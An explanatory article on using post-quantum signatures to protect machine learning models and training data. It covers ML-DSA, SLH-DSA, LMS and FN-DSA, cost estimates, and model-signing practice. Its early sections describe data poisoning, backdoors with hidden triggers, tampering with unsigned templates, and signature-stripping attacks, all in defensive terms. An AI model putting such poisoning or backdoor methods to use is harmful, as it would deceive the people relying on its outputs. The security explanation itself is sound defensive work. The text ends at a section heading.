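# Post-quantum cryptography for protecting machine learning training and inference against tampering

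## Tampering, poisoning and adversarial inputs, and what a quantum computer changes

Post-quantum cryptography replaces today's public-key methods with ones that run on ordinary computers but are meant to withstand an attacker with a large quantum computer. For machine learning, the most important method is the digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. Publishers use signatures to vouch for software and, increasingly, for models and datasets. The most widely used signatures rely on two mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. That threat is still in the future. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating as of October 2025 was 15.

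Better signatures would not protect a model against every kind of attack on AI, because some attacks happen before anyone has signed anything and others don't change any files. One example, followed from start to finish, shows the difference.

### A hospital's model, from its data to its answers

A hospital wants an assistant that summarises patient notes and suggests drug doses. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The hospital fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on patient records bought from a data vendor, then serves it to its doctors.

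Data collection comes first. The maker of the open model trained it on text from the web, so anyone who can publish a page could have written some of that text. The vendor's staff and whoever labelled the records had a much better chance of tampering with the second dataset. *Data poisoning* means changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a labeller could change a few dozen entries so that a dangerous drug combination counts as safe. A few dozen can be enough. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from street recordings and relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, 0.5% of the dataset. Over three training runs, the network misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 0.5% figure understates the scale of the attack, though, because the training set held only about 182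 truck clips and about a quarter of them were mislabelled.

Training also involves other people, including engineers, cloud contractors and software library developers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards body NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists control of the source code, including the random number generator, among an attacker's possible powers. Someone with that access can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The hospital's assistant might suggest sound doses for every patient except those whose notes mention a certain made-up clinic. The term applies however the attacker planted the behaviour, which can also be done with poisoned records or an edit to the finished weights.

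A finished model is a set of files, and *model tampering* is any unauthorised change to its weights, or to the code and configuration that accompany them, after the maker has finished it. Vassilev and colleagues class some such changes as "model poisoning", a term that also covers malicious updates during training. An administrator or an intruder with write access could tamper with the model in storage. During distribution, so could the hub from which the hospital downloads it, or anyone who has taken over the maker's account there. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list the replacement of a model with malware among the risks of open models, and report that attackers have already exploited some of those risks. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant at an industry meeting in 2024 called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes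 from its claimed author and that nobody has altered it.

The hospital then fine-tunes the model, so its weights no longer match anything the maker vouched for. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the need to measure and sign a model again after fine-tuning among the ways models differ from ordinary software. In this case, only the hospital can do this.

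Serving software reads other files besides a model's weights, such as the template that determines how it wraps a doctor's question before the model sees it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some of the files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and metadata open to later change. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at inference time prevents the attack that the paper demonstrates. A signature helps only if someone checks it. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking those signatures on the download path remains a manual job.

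At inference, when the model answers questions, whoever runs the servers could tamper with the service by substituting a cheaper or altered model, and a doctor who sees only text would have trouble noticing. Even if the operator is honest, a doctor might paste in a referral letter from someone who cannot touch the hospital's files but has worded the letter so that the assistant picks out the wrong dose. Such a letter is an *adversarial input*, an input crafted so that an unaltered, correctly running model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The best-known cases come from computer vision. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered images that led systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs. An adversarial input resembles a backdoor trigger in that both arrive with the question, but a trigger works only if someone has already interfered with the model or its data.

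### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or digest. SHA-256, the most common one, turns the hospital's 140 GB model into 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the model gives a completely different digest. If the hospital knows the right digest, it can hash its download and compare the two. This is the simplest *integrity check*, a test that a file is exactly what a named party vouched for. It doesn't protect against tampering if the digest comes from the same place as the model, because an attacker there could replace both.

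For many files there is the Merkle tree. Say the model consists of four files: two with weights (F₁ and F₂), a template (F₃) and a configuration file (F₄). The maker hashes each to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes the digests in pairs:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Any change to the template changes h₃, which changes h₃₄, which changes the root. Someone who holds only the root can check the template with two more values, h₄ and h₁₂. Doubling the number of files adds one more value, so checking one file among a million takes about twenty. Dahme builds such a tree over a dataset. Each leaf covers a record's identifier, its label and the digests of its files, so changing one label changes the root.

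A digital signature ties the digest to a person or a company. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. In practice, the signing tool hashes the file and signs only the digest. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing framework, does this with the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA. The signature on a 140 GB model therefore covers only a few bytes directly, and it can be no more secure than the hash function that produced them.

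The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A certification authority confirms this by using its own key to sign a certificate, which states that the key belongs to the company. The hospital's software already trusts the authority's key, or a key used to certify it. If the authority's key is weak, a forger can issue a certificate in the maker's name for the forger's own key, however strong the maker's signature scheme is.

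Cryptographers use a game to define what a signature must withstand. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may then request signatures on any messages it likes, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never asked to have signed. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computation wins with more than negligible probability. The game deliberately gives the attacker this much freedom because a real attacker sees every signature the maker has published and may be able to get a harmless file signed as well.

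In the post-quantum version of the game, the attacker may use a quantum computer for its own calculations, while the signer remains an ordinary machine. Researchers also study attacks that require the victim to run its secret-key operations on quantum hardware. Preuß Mattsson, Smeets and Thormarker (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*, consider these attacks of limited interest because cryptography will keep running on ordinary computers for the foreseeable future.

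Stealing the key does not count as forging a signature, and neither does persuading the signer to sign something bad, such as records that a labeller has already poisoned before the vendor signs them.

### How Shor's algorithm recovers a signing key

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows the primes can sign. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds them by choosing a number a and working out the period with which the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on repeat after division by N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share with 15 the factors 3 and 5, which are the two primes.

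For a 2,048-bit N, the list is far too long for any ordinary computer to find the period this way. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for an enormous range of exponents in superposition, a combination of many states at once. Reading out the result yields only one state, at random, so superposition alone would be useless. Shor found a sequence of operations that makes the useless outcomes largely cancel and leaves, with good probability, a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period. If the period is odd or otherwise unhelpful, the attacker tries another a. The step that takes the most computation is raising a number to a power modulo N, which an RSA signer also does. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues therefore observe that the attack is essentially as efficient as producing an RSA signature, only on a quantum computer.

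In an elliptic-curve signature scheme, the private key is a number m, and the public key is the point Q reached by adding together m copies of a fixed point P on a curve. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which formalises the attack in a proof assistant, states the problem for the standard curve P-256 as finding m given P and Q = [m]P. The point [x]P + [y]Q stays the same when x increases by m and y decreases by 1. A variant of Shor's algorithm finds this repeating pattern, which reveals m.

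The attacker now holds the maker's key, so a signature made with it on a doctored model passes every check that a genuine one would, and stricter verification cannot fix this. The attack also needs few resources by the standards of quantum algorithms. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a design for 256-bit curves that uses 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. The design would fit on fewer than half a million physical qubits. Five years earlier, Preuß Mattsson and colleagues wrote of thousands of logical qubits and millions of physical ones. There is still no agreement on when anyone will build such a machine.

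### Why Grover's algorithm does so much less

Nobody has found a comparable hidden pattern in the standard hash functions or in ciphers such as AES. An attacker therefore has to search for the answer, and the best general quantum method for this is Grover's algorithm. It finds one right answer among N candidates in about (π/4)√N steps, while an ordinary search needs on the order of N. All candidates start equally likely, and each step makes the right one slightly more likely to appear on measurement. Finding an AES-128 key among 2¹²⁸ possibilities would take roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which is why many people believe that quantum computers halve the strength of every key.

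In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda argues that searching for an AES-128 key with Grover's algorithm is impractical, and his estimates leave a wide margin for error. The algorithm's steps must run one after another, so splitting the work among machines helps much less than in an ordinary search. Finishing ten times faster takes a hundred times as many machines. He estimates that an attacker would need about 140 trillion quantum computers to find a single key, even if they were fast, error-free and ran for ten years without interruption. By his reckoning, that takes about 4 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm.

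NIST makes the same distinction in its draft transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). The agency classes RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures as vulnerable, but does not expect to have to move away from the existing families of ciphers and hash functions. It does plan to drop a few weaker variants at the 112-bit security level.

To swap the hospital's model for another under an already published SHA-256 digest, the attacker needs a second file that hashes to that digest. This is closely related to the *preimage* problem, which is to find any input that produces a given digest. Either problem takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on ordinary computers or about 2¹²⁸ Grover steps on a quantum computer. Each Grover step is a full SHA-256 computation on error-corrected hardware, and *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks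 on SHA-2 and SHA-3* (2016) puts the whole attack at about 2¹⁵⁴ error-correction cycles. At one microsecond per cycle, a single machine would run for more than 10³² years. This is an estimate, not a lower bound, and better circuits could reduce it, but they would have to reduce it by a very large factor to make the attack practical.

A *collision* is any two inputs with the same digest. Because the attacker can choose both inputs, finding a collision is much easier than finding an input that matches a given digest. It takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts without a quantum computer, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A dishonest vendor could prepare a clean set of records and a poisoned set with the same digest, have an auditor sign the clean set, and deliver the poisoned one, for which the signature would also be valid. Researchers have found a collision in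 SHA-1, an older and weaker hash function, in 2⁶³ evaluations.

In theory, a quantum computer also speeds up the search for collisions, to about 2⁸⁵ evaluations for SHA-256. But Preuß Mattsson and colleagues point out that the method also needs around 2⁸⁵ units of quantum-accessible hardware, and that a cluster of about 2⁴³ cheap ordinary chips would finish in similar time. Another quantum method can be divided efficiently among many machines, but this doesn't reduce the total work. *Time-Space Complexity of Quantum Search Algorithms in Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (2018) estimates that 2⁶⁴ machines working together would need more than 10²² qubits and would still have to perform about 2⁸⁰ operations in sequence.

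The 128-bit figure applies to SHA-256 for two unrelated reasons. Grover's algorithm reduces the work of finding a preimage to 2¹²⁸ steps, while finding a collision already took 2¹²⁸ steps without a quantum computer. Dahme writes that SHA-256 in a Merkle tree "retains 128-bit post-quantum security under Grover's algorithm". The figure is correct, but if the party that supplies the records might cheat, the limit comes from collisions rather than Grover's algorithm. Confusing the two can also lead someone to halve the 128 bits for collisions to 64 to account for quantum attacks, and so replace a sound hash function unnecessarily.

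In the referral letter attack on the hospital, the attacker does not need to forge a signature or create a file whose hash matches another's, so a quantum computer makes no difference.

| Attack | What changes | Stage | Must the attacker break cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning before the vendor signs | Records or labels | Data collection | No |
| Data poisoning after the vendor signs | Signed records | Storage, distribution | Yes, if the hospital checks the signature; Shor's algorithm would forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
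| Backdoor planted during training | Training data, code or weights | Training | No, if the maker then signs the result |
| Model tampering with files that the maker signed and the hospital checks | Weights, code or configuration | Storage, distribution, loading | Yes; Shor's algorithm would forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| Model tampering with unsigned or unchecked files | Often templates and metadata | Storage, distribution, loading | No |
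| Twin files with one digest | The signed version gives way to its twin | Made before signing, swapped afterwards | Yes, by finding a collision; known quantum methods give no practical help |
| Adversarial input | Only the input | Inference | No |

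## How quantum-resistant signatures work

A replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures must prevent anyone from working out the private key from the public key, even with a quantum computer. In 2016, NIST opened a public competition for such schemes and for new encryption methods, and it received 82 entries, according to its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). The competition has produced two signature standards so far. ML-DSA, for general use, hides the private key in a large system of equations with small errors, while SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. NIST is still working on a standard for another entry, FN-DSA, and has also approved two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, which require more care from the signer.

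### ML-DSA: equations with small errors

A computer can easily solve a thousand linear equations in a thousand unknowns by eliminating one unknown at a time. If each equation is off by a small unknown amount, this method fails because each step multiplies and combines the errors until they hide the answer. Solving equations with such errors is called the *learning with errors* problem, and nobody has found an efficient way to do it on ordinary or quantum computers.

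The arithmetic in ML-DSA wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus, much as hours do on a clock. Patton and Schwabe (2025) use this comparison in *Prepping for post-quantum*. ML-DSA's modulus is 8,380,417. The example below uses a modulus of 1,000, so only the last three digits of any result count, and it uses single numbers instead of ML-DSA's large grids of numbers.

The maker of a model publishes A = 357 and picks two secrets between −2 and 2, say s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1. It then computes

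t = A·s₁ + s₂ = 714 − 1 = 713

and publishes t as well. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ by dividing t by A. An attacker on this toy scheme could simply try all five values of s₁, but in ML-DSA-44, the smallest of the standard's three versions, each secret consists of 1,024 such numbers.

To sign, the maker has to show that it knows s₁ without giving it away. It picks a random mask y, here between −20 and 20. Say y = 13. Then A·y = 4,641, which wraps to 641, and the maker keeps only the hundreds digit, 6. It hashes the message together with this 6 to get a challenge c, here a number between −3 and 3. If the hash gives c = 3, the response is

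z = y + c·s₁ = 13 + 6 = 19.

Publishing this response would leak part of the secret. Since y = z − c·s₁, anyone can calculate the mask that each possible value of s₁ would imply. The mask would be 22 for s₁ = −1 and 25 for s₁ = −2. Both are out of range, so s₁ cannot be negative, and further signatures of this kind would soon reveal its exact value. The product c·s₁ never exceeds 6 in size, so a response between −14 and 14 is equally compatible with all five possible values of s₁. The maker discards any response outside that range and starts again with a new mask.

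Suppose the next mask is y = −8. Then A·y = −2,856, which wraps to 144, whose hundreds digit is 1. If hashing the message with that digit gives c = 2, the response is z = −8 + 4 = −4, which is safe to publish. The signature is the pair (c, z) = (2, −4).

The hospital, which has the message, the signature and the public key, computes

A·z − c·t = −1,428 − 1,426 = −2,854, which wraps to 146.

The hospital gets 146, whose hundreds digit is 1. Hashing the message with 1 gives 2, which matches c, and z lies between −14 and 14, so the signature is valid. The hospital gets 146 instead of 144 because its calculation simplifies to A·y − c·s₂, and it cannot remove the small term c·s₂. That term can change the hundreds digit only near a multiple of 100, so the maker also discards any attempt in which the last two digits of A·y − c·s₂ are below 6 or above 93. This also stops signatures from leaking s₂.

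A forger with a doctored model could choose a hundreds digit, hash it with the model to get c, and look for a z that gives A·z − c·t that hundreds digit. This would be easy if z could be any size, but z has more than a thousand coefficients that must all be small, and nobody knows an efficient way to find such a z either. The forger could instead guess the challenge first and choose the other values to fit it. The guess is right one time in seven in the example, but ML-DSA-44 has about 2¹⁹² possible challenges.

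The maker must use each mask only once. If the maker signed another message with y = −8 and the challenge was −1, the response would be −10. The two responses differ by 6 and the two challenges by 3, and dividing 6 by 3 gives s₁ = 2. By default under the standard, the maker derives each mask from fresh randomness, a stored secret and the message, so a faulty random number generator alone would not cause a mask to repeat.

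In ML-DSA-44, the mask's coefficients have absolute values up to 131,072, and those of the product of challenge and secret up to 78. Each coefficient of z has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of falling outside the safe range, so all 1,024 pass about 54% of the time. The check on the low digits succeeds about 43% of the time. Both checks therefore succeed in about 23.5% of attempts, which gives the average of 4.25 attempts per signature that NIST lists.

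The response z takes up 2,304 of the signature's 2,420 bytes. To keep the public key small, the maker replaces the grid A, which needs 11,776 bytes, with a 32-byte seed from which anyone can regenerate it. The maker also drops the 13 lowest bits of each number in t and adds a short hint to each signature so that verifiers can still recover the right high digits.

### SLH-DSA: signatures from hash functions alone

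SLH-DSA relies on hash functions being easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a signer wants to sign a single digit from 0 to 15. The signer picks a secret value and hashes it 15 times, each time hashing the previous result. The last value in this chain is the public key. To sign a 9, the signer releases the value after nine hashes, and a verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the result matches the public key.

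Releasing this value alone would be unsafe, because anyone could hash it once more and turn a signature on 9 into a signature on 10. The signer therefore keeps a second chain for a check digit, 15 − 9 = 6, and also releases the value after six steps of that chain. A signature on 10 needs the check digit 5, so a forger would have to reverse the hash to get from the sixth value back to the fifth.

The method is safe for only one signature. If the signer reuses the chains to sign a 4, the new signature reveals the fourth value of the main chain and the eleventh of the check chain. A forger who has seen both signatures can then hash forwards from the fourth value of the main chain and the sixth of the check chain to sign 5, 6, 7 or 8.

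WOTS+, the one-time scheme inside SLH-DSA, works this way with more digits. At the lowest security level, it splits a 128-bit value into 32 digits and adds three check digits that cover all 32, so a signature has 35 chain values of 16 bytes each.

A publisher needs more than one signature per key, so SLH-DSA puts many one-time keys at the bottom of a Merkle tree, whose root can serve as the public key for all of them. Each signature includes the hashes that link its one-time key to the root. A single tree big enough for every future signature would take too long to build, so NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies a tree of trees. In SLH-DSA-128s, one of the two variants at the lowest security level, the top tree has 512 one-time keys, each of which signs the root of another tree with 512 keys. This pattern continues for seven layers in total, and the bottom layer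 has 2⁶³ one-time keys.

No computer could store them all, so the signer derives every secret value from one short seed and the value's position in the structure. This lets it build only the seven trees on the path from the top to the chosen key for each signature. A one-time key in the upper layers may appear in many signatures, but it always signs the same root, so reusing it gives a forger no new information.

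An SLH-DSA signer keeps no record of which keys it has used. It hashes each message with a random value and uses part of the digest to choose a position at the bottom of the key tree. Two messages might get the same position, which would be dangerous if a one-time key signed them directly. SLH-DSA therefore signs them with a *few-time* scheme called FORS, which remains secure if a key is reused a few times.

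A small version of FORS has three trees with four secret values each, numbered 0 to 3. To sign the six-bit digest 10 01 11, the signer uses each pair of bits to select a value from one tree. The signer releases value 2 from the first tree, value 1 from the second and value 3 from the third, along with the hashes that link each value to its tree's root. If the same FORS key later signs 00 01 10, a forger who sees both signatures knows two values in each outer tree and one in the middle tree. The forger can combine these into signatures on four of the 64 possible digests, including two the signer never signed.

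SLH-DSA-128s has 14 FORS trees with 4,096 values each. Even after eight signatures from one FORS key, a random digest would select only values already released about once in 10³⁸ tries. Each bottom-layer one-time key signs one FORS public key, which links the message to the root at the top. A verifier starts from the message, computes each layer's root from the one below, and accepts the signature if the final root equals the one in the maker's 32-byte public key.

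SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to generate. Of the 7,856 bytes in an SLH-DSA-128s signature, the FORS part takes 2,912, and the seven layers of one-time signatures and linking hashes take 4,928. Building the trees takes about two million hash computations, while verifying a signature takes about two thousand. The other variant, SLH-DSA-128f, has 22 layers of trees with eight keys each. It signs about 20 times faster, but its 22 one-time signatures bring the total to 17,088 bytes. Signatures reach 49,856 bytes at the highest security level, according to Project Eleven's *SLH-DSA*.

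### LMS and XMSS: smaller signatures that need a reliable counter

LMS and XMSS also place one-time keys under a Merkle tree. The signer uses the keys in order and keeps count, so no two messages share a one-time key. These schemes therefore don't need FORS or an enormous number of positions, and an LMS signature can be as short as 1,112 bytes. The LMS version in the table below uses a 20-level tree, enough for about a million signatures.

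If the count ever goes backwards, the scheme fails as described above for the digits 9 and 4. This could happen if an administrator restored the signing machine from last month's backup, or copied the key to a spare machine that started from the same count. The signatures would still be valid, and nobody would see an error message. A forger who found two signatures from one key could vary an unimportant field in a doctored model until its digest was one they could sign using those two signatures. Encryption Consulting describes tracking used keys as an operational hazard that SLH-DSA removes.

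A publisher who signs a few models a year is better off with SLH-DSA than with LMS. An LMS key that allows a million signatures would last indefinitely, and staff could keep it on one offline device and write down the count at each use. But a restored backup, replaced hardware or staff who have forgotten the procedure could still cause a one-time key to be reused, and long gaps between signatures make some of these more likely. Compared with SLH-DSA-128s, LMS saves only about a second of signing time and less than 7 kB on a 140 GB download. LMS makes more sense for a small device that has little memory for signatures and checks them often.

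A planned variant, SLH-DSA-128-24, would suit such a publisher even better. It limits each key to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) signatures. This limit reduces the signature size to 3,856 bytes and makes verification ten times faster than with SLH-DSA-128s, but signing takes about 500 times as long. The signer has to stay below the limit but doesn't need an exact record of individual keys.

### FN-DSA: short signatures and floating-point arithmetic

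FN-DSA, which its designers called Falcon, belongs to the lattice family like ML-DSA but works differently. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, two arrows can describe it if their whole-number combinations reach every point. Many pairs of arrows describe the same lattice. For example, the maker's private arrows could be (7, 2) and (−3, 7), and the public ones (55, 0) and (31, 1).

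To sign, the maker hashes the message to a target, say (20, 30), and looks for a lattice point nearby. The target is about 4.18 times the first private arrow plus 3.09 times the second. Rounding these multiples to 4 and 3 gives the lattice point (19, 29), about 1.4 units from the target. A forger who uses the public arrows instead gets multiples of −16.5 and 30. Rounding the first to −17 gives (−5, 30), which is 25 units away. The verifier uses the public arrows to confirm that a signature is a lattice point and accepts it only if it is close enough to the target. In two dimensions a forger could find a good point by trial and error, but FN-DSA-512 works in 1,024 dimensions.

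Simple rounding would reveal the private arrows, because over many signatures the gaps between targets and signatures fill a parallelogram whose sides are those arrows. FN-DSA therefore picks at random among nearby points, following a bell-shaped distribution that doesn't depend on the private arrows. Computing that distribution takes floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding of fractions can vary with the processor or the order of operations. The standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA forbid floating-point arithmetic.

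In *FIPS 206 Status Update*, a presentation of NIST's plans for the scheme, Perlner stresses that signatures with the wrong distribution can leak the private key. NIST intends to prescribe even the order of operations and to require that signing software reproduce its test results exactly. It also plans to rule out signing without fresh randomness, because without it a rounding difference could produce two different signatures for the same hash. Verification uses no floating-point arithmetic, so only the maker of the model faces these difficulties, not the hospital.

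The FN-DSA standard (FIPS 206) is running late. In August 2024, NIST planned to publish a draft by the end of the year, according to Design and Reuse's *NIST Releases First 3 Finalized Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*. The draft entered NIST's approval process only on 28 August 2025, as Kelly (2025) reported in *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST*. In early September 2026, wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* still listed the first public draft as unpublished. Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025), in *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, expected the standard in late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks optimistic, because a public comment period has to follow the draft.

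### Hybrid signatures

A maker that doesn't want to rely on new mathematics alone can sign the same data with two schemes, such as ML-DSA-44 and the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519, and require verifiers to accept a file only if both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both schemes. ML-DSA protects against a quantum computer, and Ed25519 protects against a flaw in ML-DSA or its software that someone discovers before large quantum computers exist. NIST compares this to putting two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Ed25519 adds only 64 bytes to the signature and 32 to the public key.

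The weak point is enforcing the rule that both signatures must be valid. Suppose an attacker with a quantum computer has recovered the maker's Ed25519 key. The attacker alters the model, signs it with that key and deletes the ML-DSA signature, which they cannot forge. Because the hospital's software must also load older models that have only an elliptic-curve signature, it accepts the one valid signature and loads the altered model.

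To prevent this, the software has to require both signatures from this maker. That requirement must come from a source the attacker can't edit, such as the maker's certificate or the hospital's own configuration. The certificate needs quantum-resistant protection too, or the attacker could forge one that lists only an Ed25519 key. A single identifier for the pair of keys also helps, because software that recognises the identifier rejects a file with only one signature.

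An attacker can strip one half from a hybrid signature without breaking either scheme. If both halves sign the same bytes, the attacker can present either one as an ordinary signature that the maker never meant to issue on its own. The maker can prevent this by adding a label such as "part of a hybrid" to the data before signing. ML-DSA accepts a context string of up to 255 bytes, which can hold the label, and for Ed25519 the maker can put it in the message. A stripped half then fails an ordinary check because the verifier hashes the message without the label. The label does not stop an attacker who has recovered the Ed25519 key, because that attacker can sign anything with or without it. The maker should therefore never register that key for use on its own.

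### Sizes and speeds

Cloudflare compared signature schemes using processor times collected in June 2026. The times below are multiples of the time ML-DSA-44 takes for the same operation, so signing values cannot be compared with verifying values. Each hybrid value is the sum of the values for its two parts.

| Scheme | Status | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing cost | Verifying cost |
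|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Vulnerable to Shor's algorithm | 32 | 64 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| RSA-2048 | Vulnerable to Shor's algorithm | 272 | 256 | 80 | 0.4 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Standard | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Standard | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 | 40 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | Standard | 32 | 17,088 | 720 | 110 |
| SLH-DSA-128-24 | Planned | 32 | 3,856 | 7,000,000 | 4 |
| LMS (20 levels) | Standard; needs a counter | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
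| FN-DSA-512 | Planned | 897 | 666 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Ed25519 with ML-DSA-44 | Hybrid | 1,344 | 2,484 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

The LMS signing figure applies to a signer with a 32 MB cache of precomputed hashes. It is hard to make FN-DSA signing both fast and secure against attackers who measure how long each step takes. ML-DSA also has two stronger versions: ML-DSA-65, with 3,309-byte signatures, and ML-DSA-87, with 4,627-byte signatures.

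Nine newer schemes are still in NIST's competition for additional signatures, and some produce much smaller signatures. SQIsign's are 148 bytes. Cloudflare expects none of the nine to be ready in time for the first move away from RSA and elliptic curves. It wants small signatures because a web server sends several of them before a page begins to load, but a model publisher has no such reason to wait for the newer schemes.

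### What it costs to sign a 140 GB model

An SLH-DSA-128f signature is 17,088 bytes, about one eight-millionth the size of the hospital's 140 GB model. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the model takes almost 19 minutes to download and the signature takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

Signing also usually takes far less computation than hashing the model. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, so hashing the model takes about 2.2 billion block operations. The two million hash computations for an SLH-DSA-128s signature are mostly single blocks, so they add about a thousandth to the work, and an ML-DSA-44 signature adds far less. The exception is SLH-DSA-128-24, which takes 500 times as much work as SLH-DSA-128s. It would need roughly a billion block operations, about half as many as hashing the model. The maker would do this work once per release.

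If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for recent chips, hashing the model takes 140 seconds. An elliptic-curve signature requires the same hashing, so switching to quantum-resistant signatures leaves the total time almost unchanged. The hospital spends the same time hashing whenever it checks the weights, such as when a server restarts. It can save time by dividing the files into pieces and hashing them in parallel as the leaves of a Merkle tree. Sixteen cores would need about nine seconds, provided the disk can deliver the data that fast.

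How the maker feeds the model to the signing software matters more than the choice of scheme. In its standard form, SLH-DSA hashes the whole message twice when signing, once to derive the random value and once to compute the digest that depends on it. Signing the 140 GB model directly would therefore double the hashing time. ML-DSA hashes the message only once, because every new attempt with another mask reuses the same 64-byte summary. With either scheme, if the maker signs only digests, as signing tools usually do, it doesn't have to send 140 GB to the device that holds its key.

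The digests must be as strong as the signature. NIST asks for digests of at least 256 bits with ML-DSA-44, 384 bits with ML-DSA-65 and 512 bits with ML-DSA-87. Signing SHA-256 digests with ML-DSA-87 therefore provides less security than ML-DSA-87 is designed to give.

Signature size becomes a problem when a vendor signs many small items one by one. Signing a million patient records individually with SLH-DSA-128f would add 17 GB of signatures, probably more than the records themselves. Even ML-DSA-44 would add 2.4 GB. If the vendor instead builds a Merkle tree over the records and signs only the root, one signature covers them all. The hashes that link a single record to the root take about 640 bytes.

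## The case for signing every model and dataset

People cannot tell by looking at a model's weights whether an attacker has altered them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), bases his argument for signing on this. In a 2026 OpenSSF podcast, he points out that users discover a malicious model only by running it, and that models are too large for anyone to inspect. A signature lets users confirm before running a model that its files are the ones the maker produced, without having to understand what is in them.

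*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes a broader case. It describes a signature as tying a named party to a claim about a model. The claim may be that the model has a certain digest, was produced by a certain process from certain inputs, or reached a certain score on a test. The hospital decides whether it trusts the party before checking the signature. A false claim can carry a valid signature, but the signer can't easily disown it, and customers who catch the signer lying can stop trusting that signer.

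CoSAI also writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a hub alters a model on its way to the user. That is true only if the hospital checks the signature and knows, from a source other than the hub, whose signature to expect.

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe what they consider the most reasonable objections to signing: open models have more urgent problems, the tools are changing too quickly to build on, and any workable solution would add too much overhead. The overhead objection is weak, since signing adds almost nothing to the time it takes to hash a 140 GB model. To show that the problem is urgent, they cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the model hub Hugging Face. Such a token could let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name. They propose that hubs adopt signing first, so that the software for training and running models can keep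 changing.

### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for model signatures, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The maker's tool first hashes every file, splitting very large ones into pieces. With 1 GB pieces, the hospital's model produces 140 digests totaling 4,480 bytes.

The tool then writes a manifest, which lists the files and their digests in a fixed form so that the same files always produce the same bytes. The maker signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file next to the model, so no model format has to change. OMS lets the maker sign with its own key, a company certificate or the login-based service described below.

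To check the download, the hospital's software verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its disk and compares each digest with the one listed in the manifest. If any digest doesn't match, the check fails. Someone who uses only some of the files can check just those.

With login-based signatures, the person running the check also has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise a stranger could upload a doctored model under a similar name, sign it with their own account, and pass the check. Maruseac says that Hugging Face already has several publishers of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and that some are security researchers who want to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it.

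An attacker who can't change the signed template might add a second one that isn't listed in the manifest, and the serving software might load that one instead. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads with unlisted components, and the hospital's software should do the same.

CoSAI wants makers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It also recommends that users check a model twice, once after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Maruseac describes automatic checking by loading software such as PyTorch as a future possibility, so for now the hospital has to arrange the second check itself.

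### Sigstore: a login instead of a long-lived key

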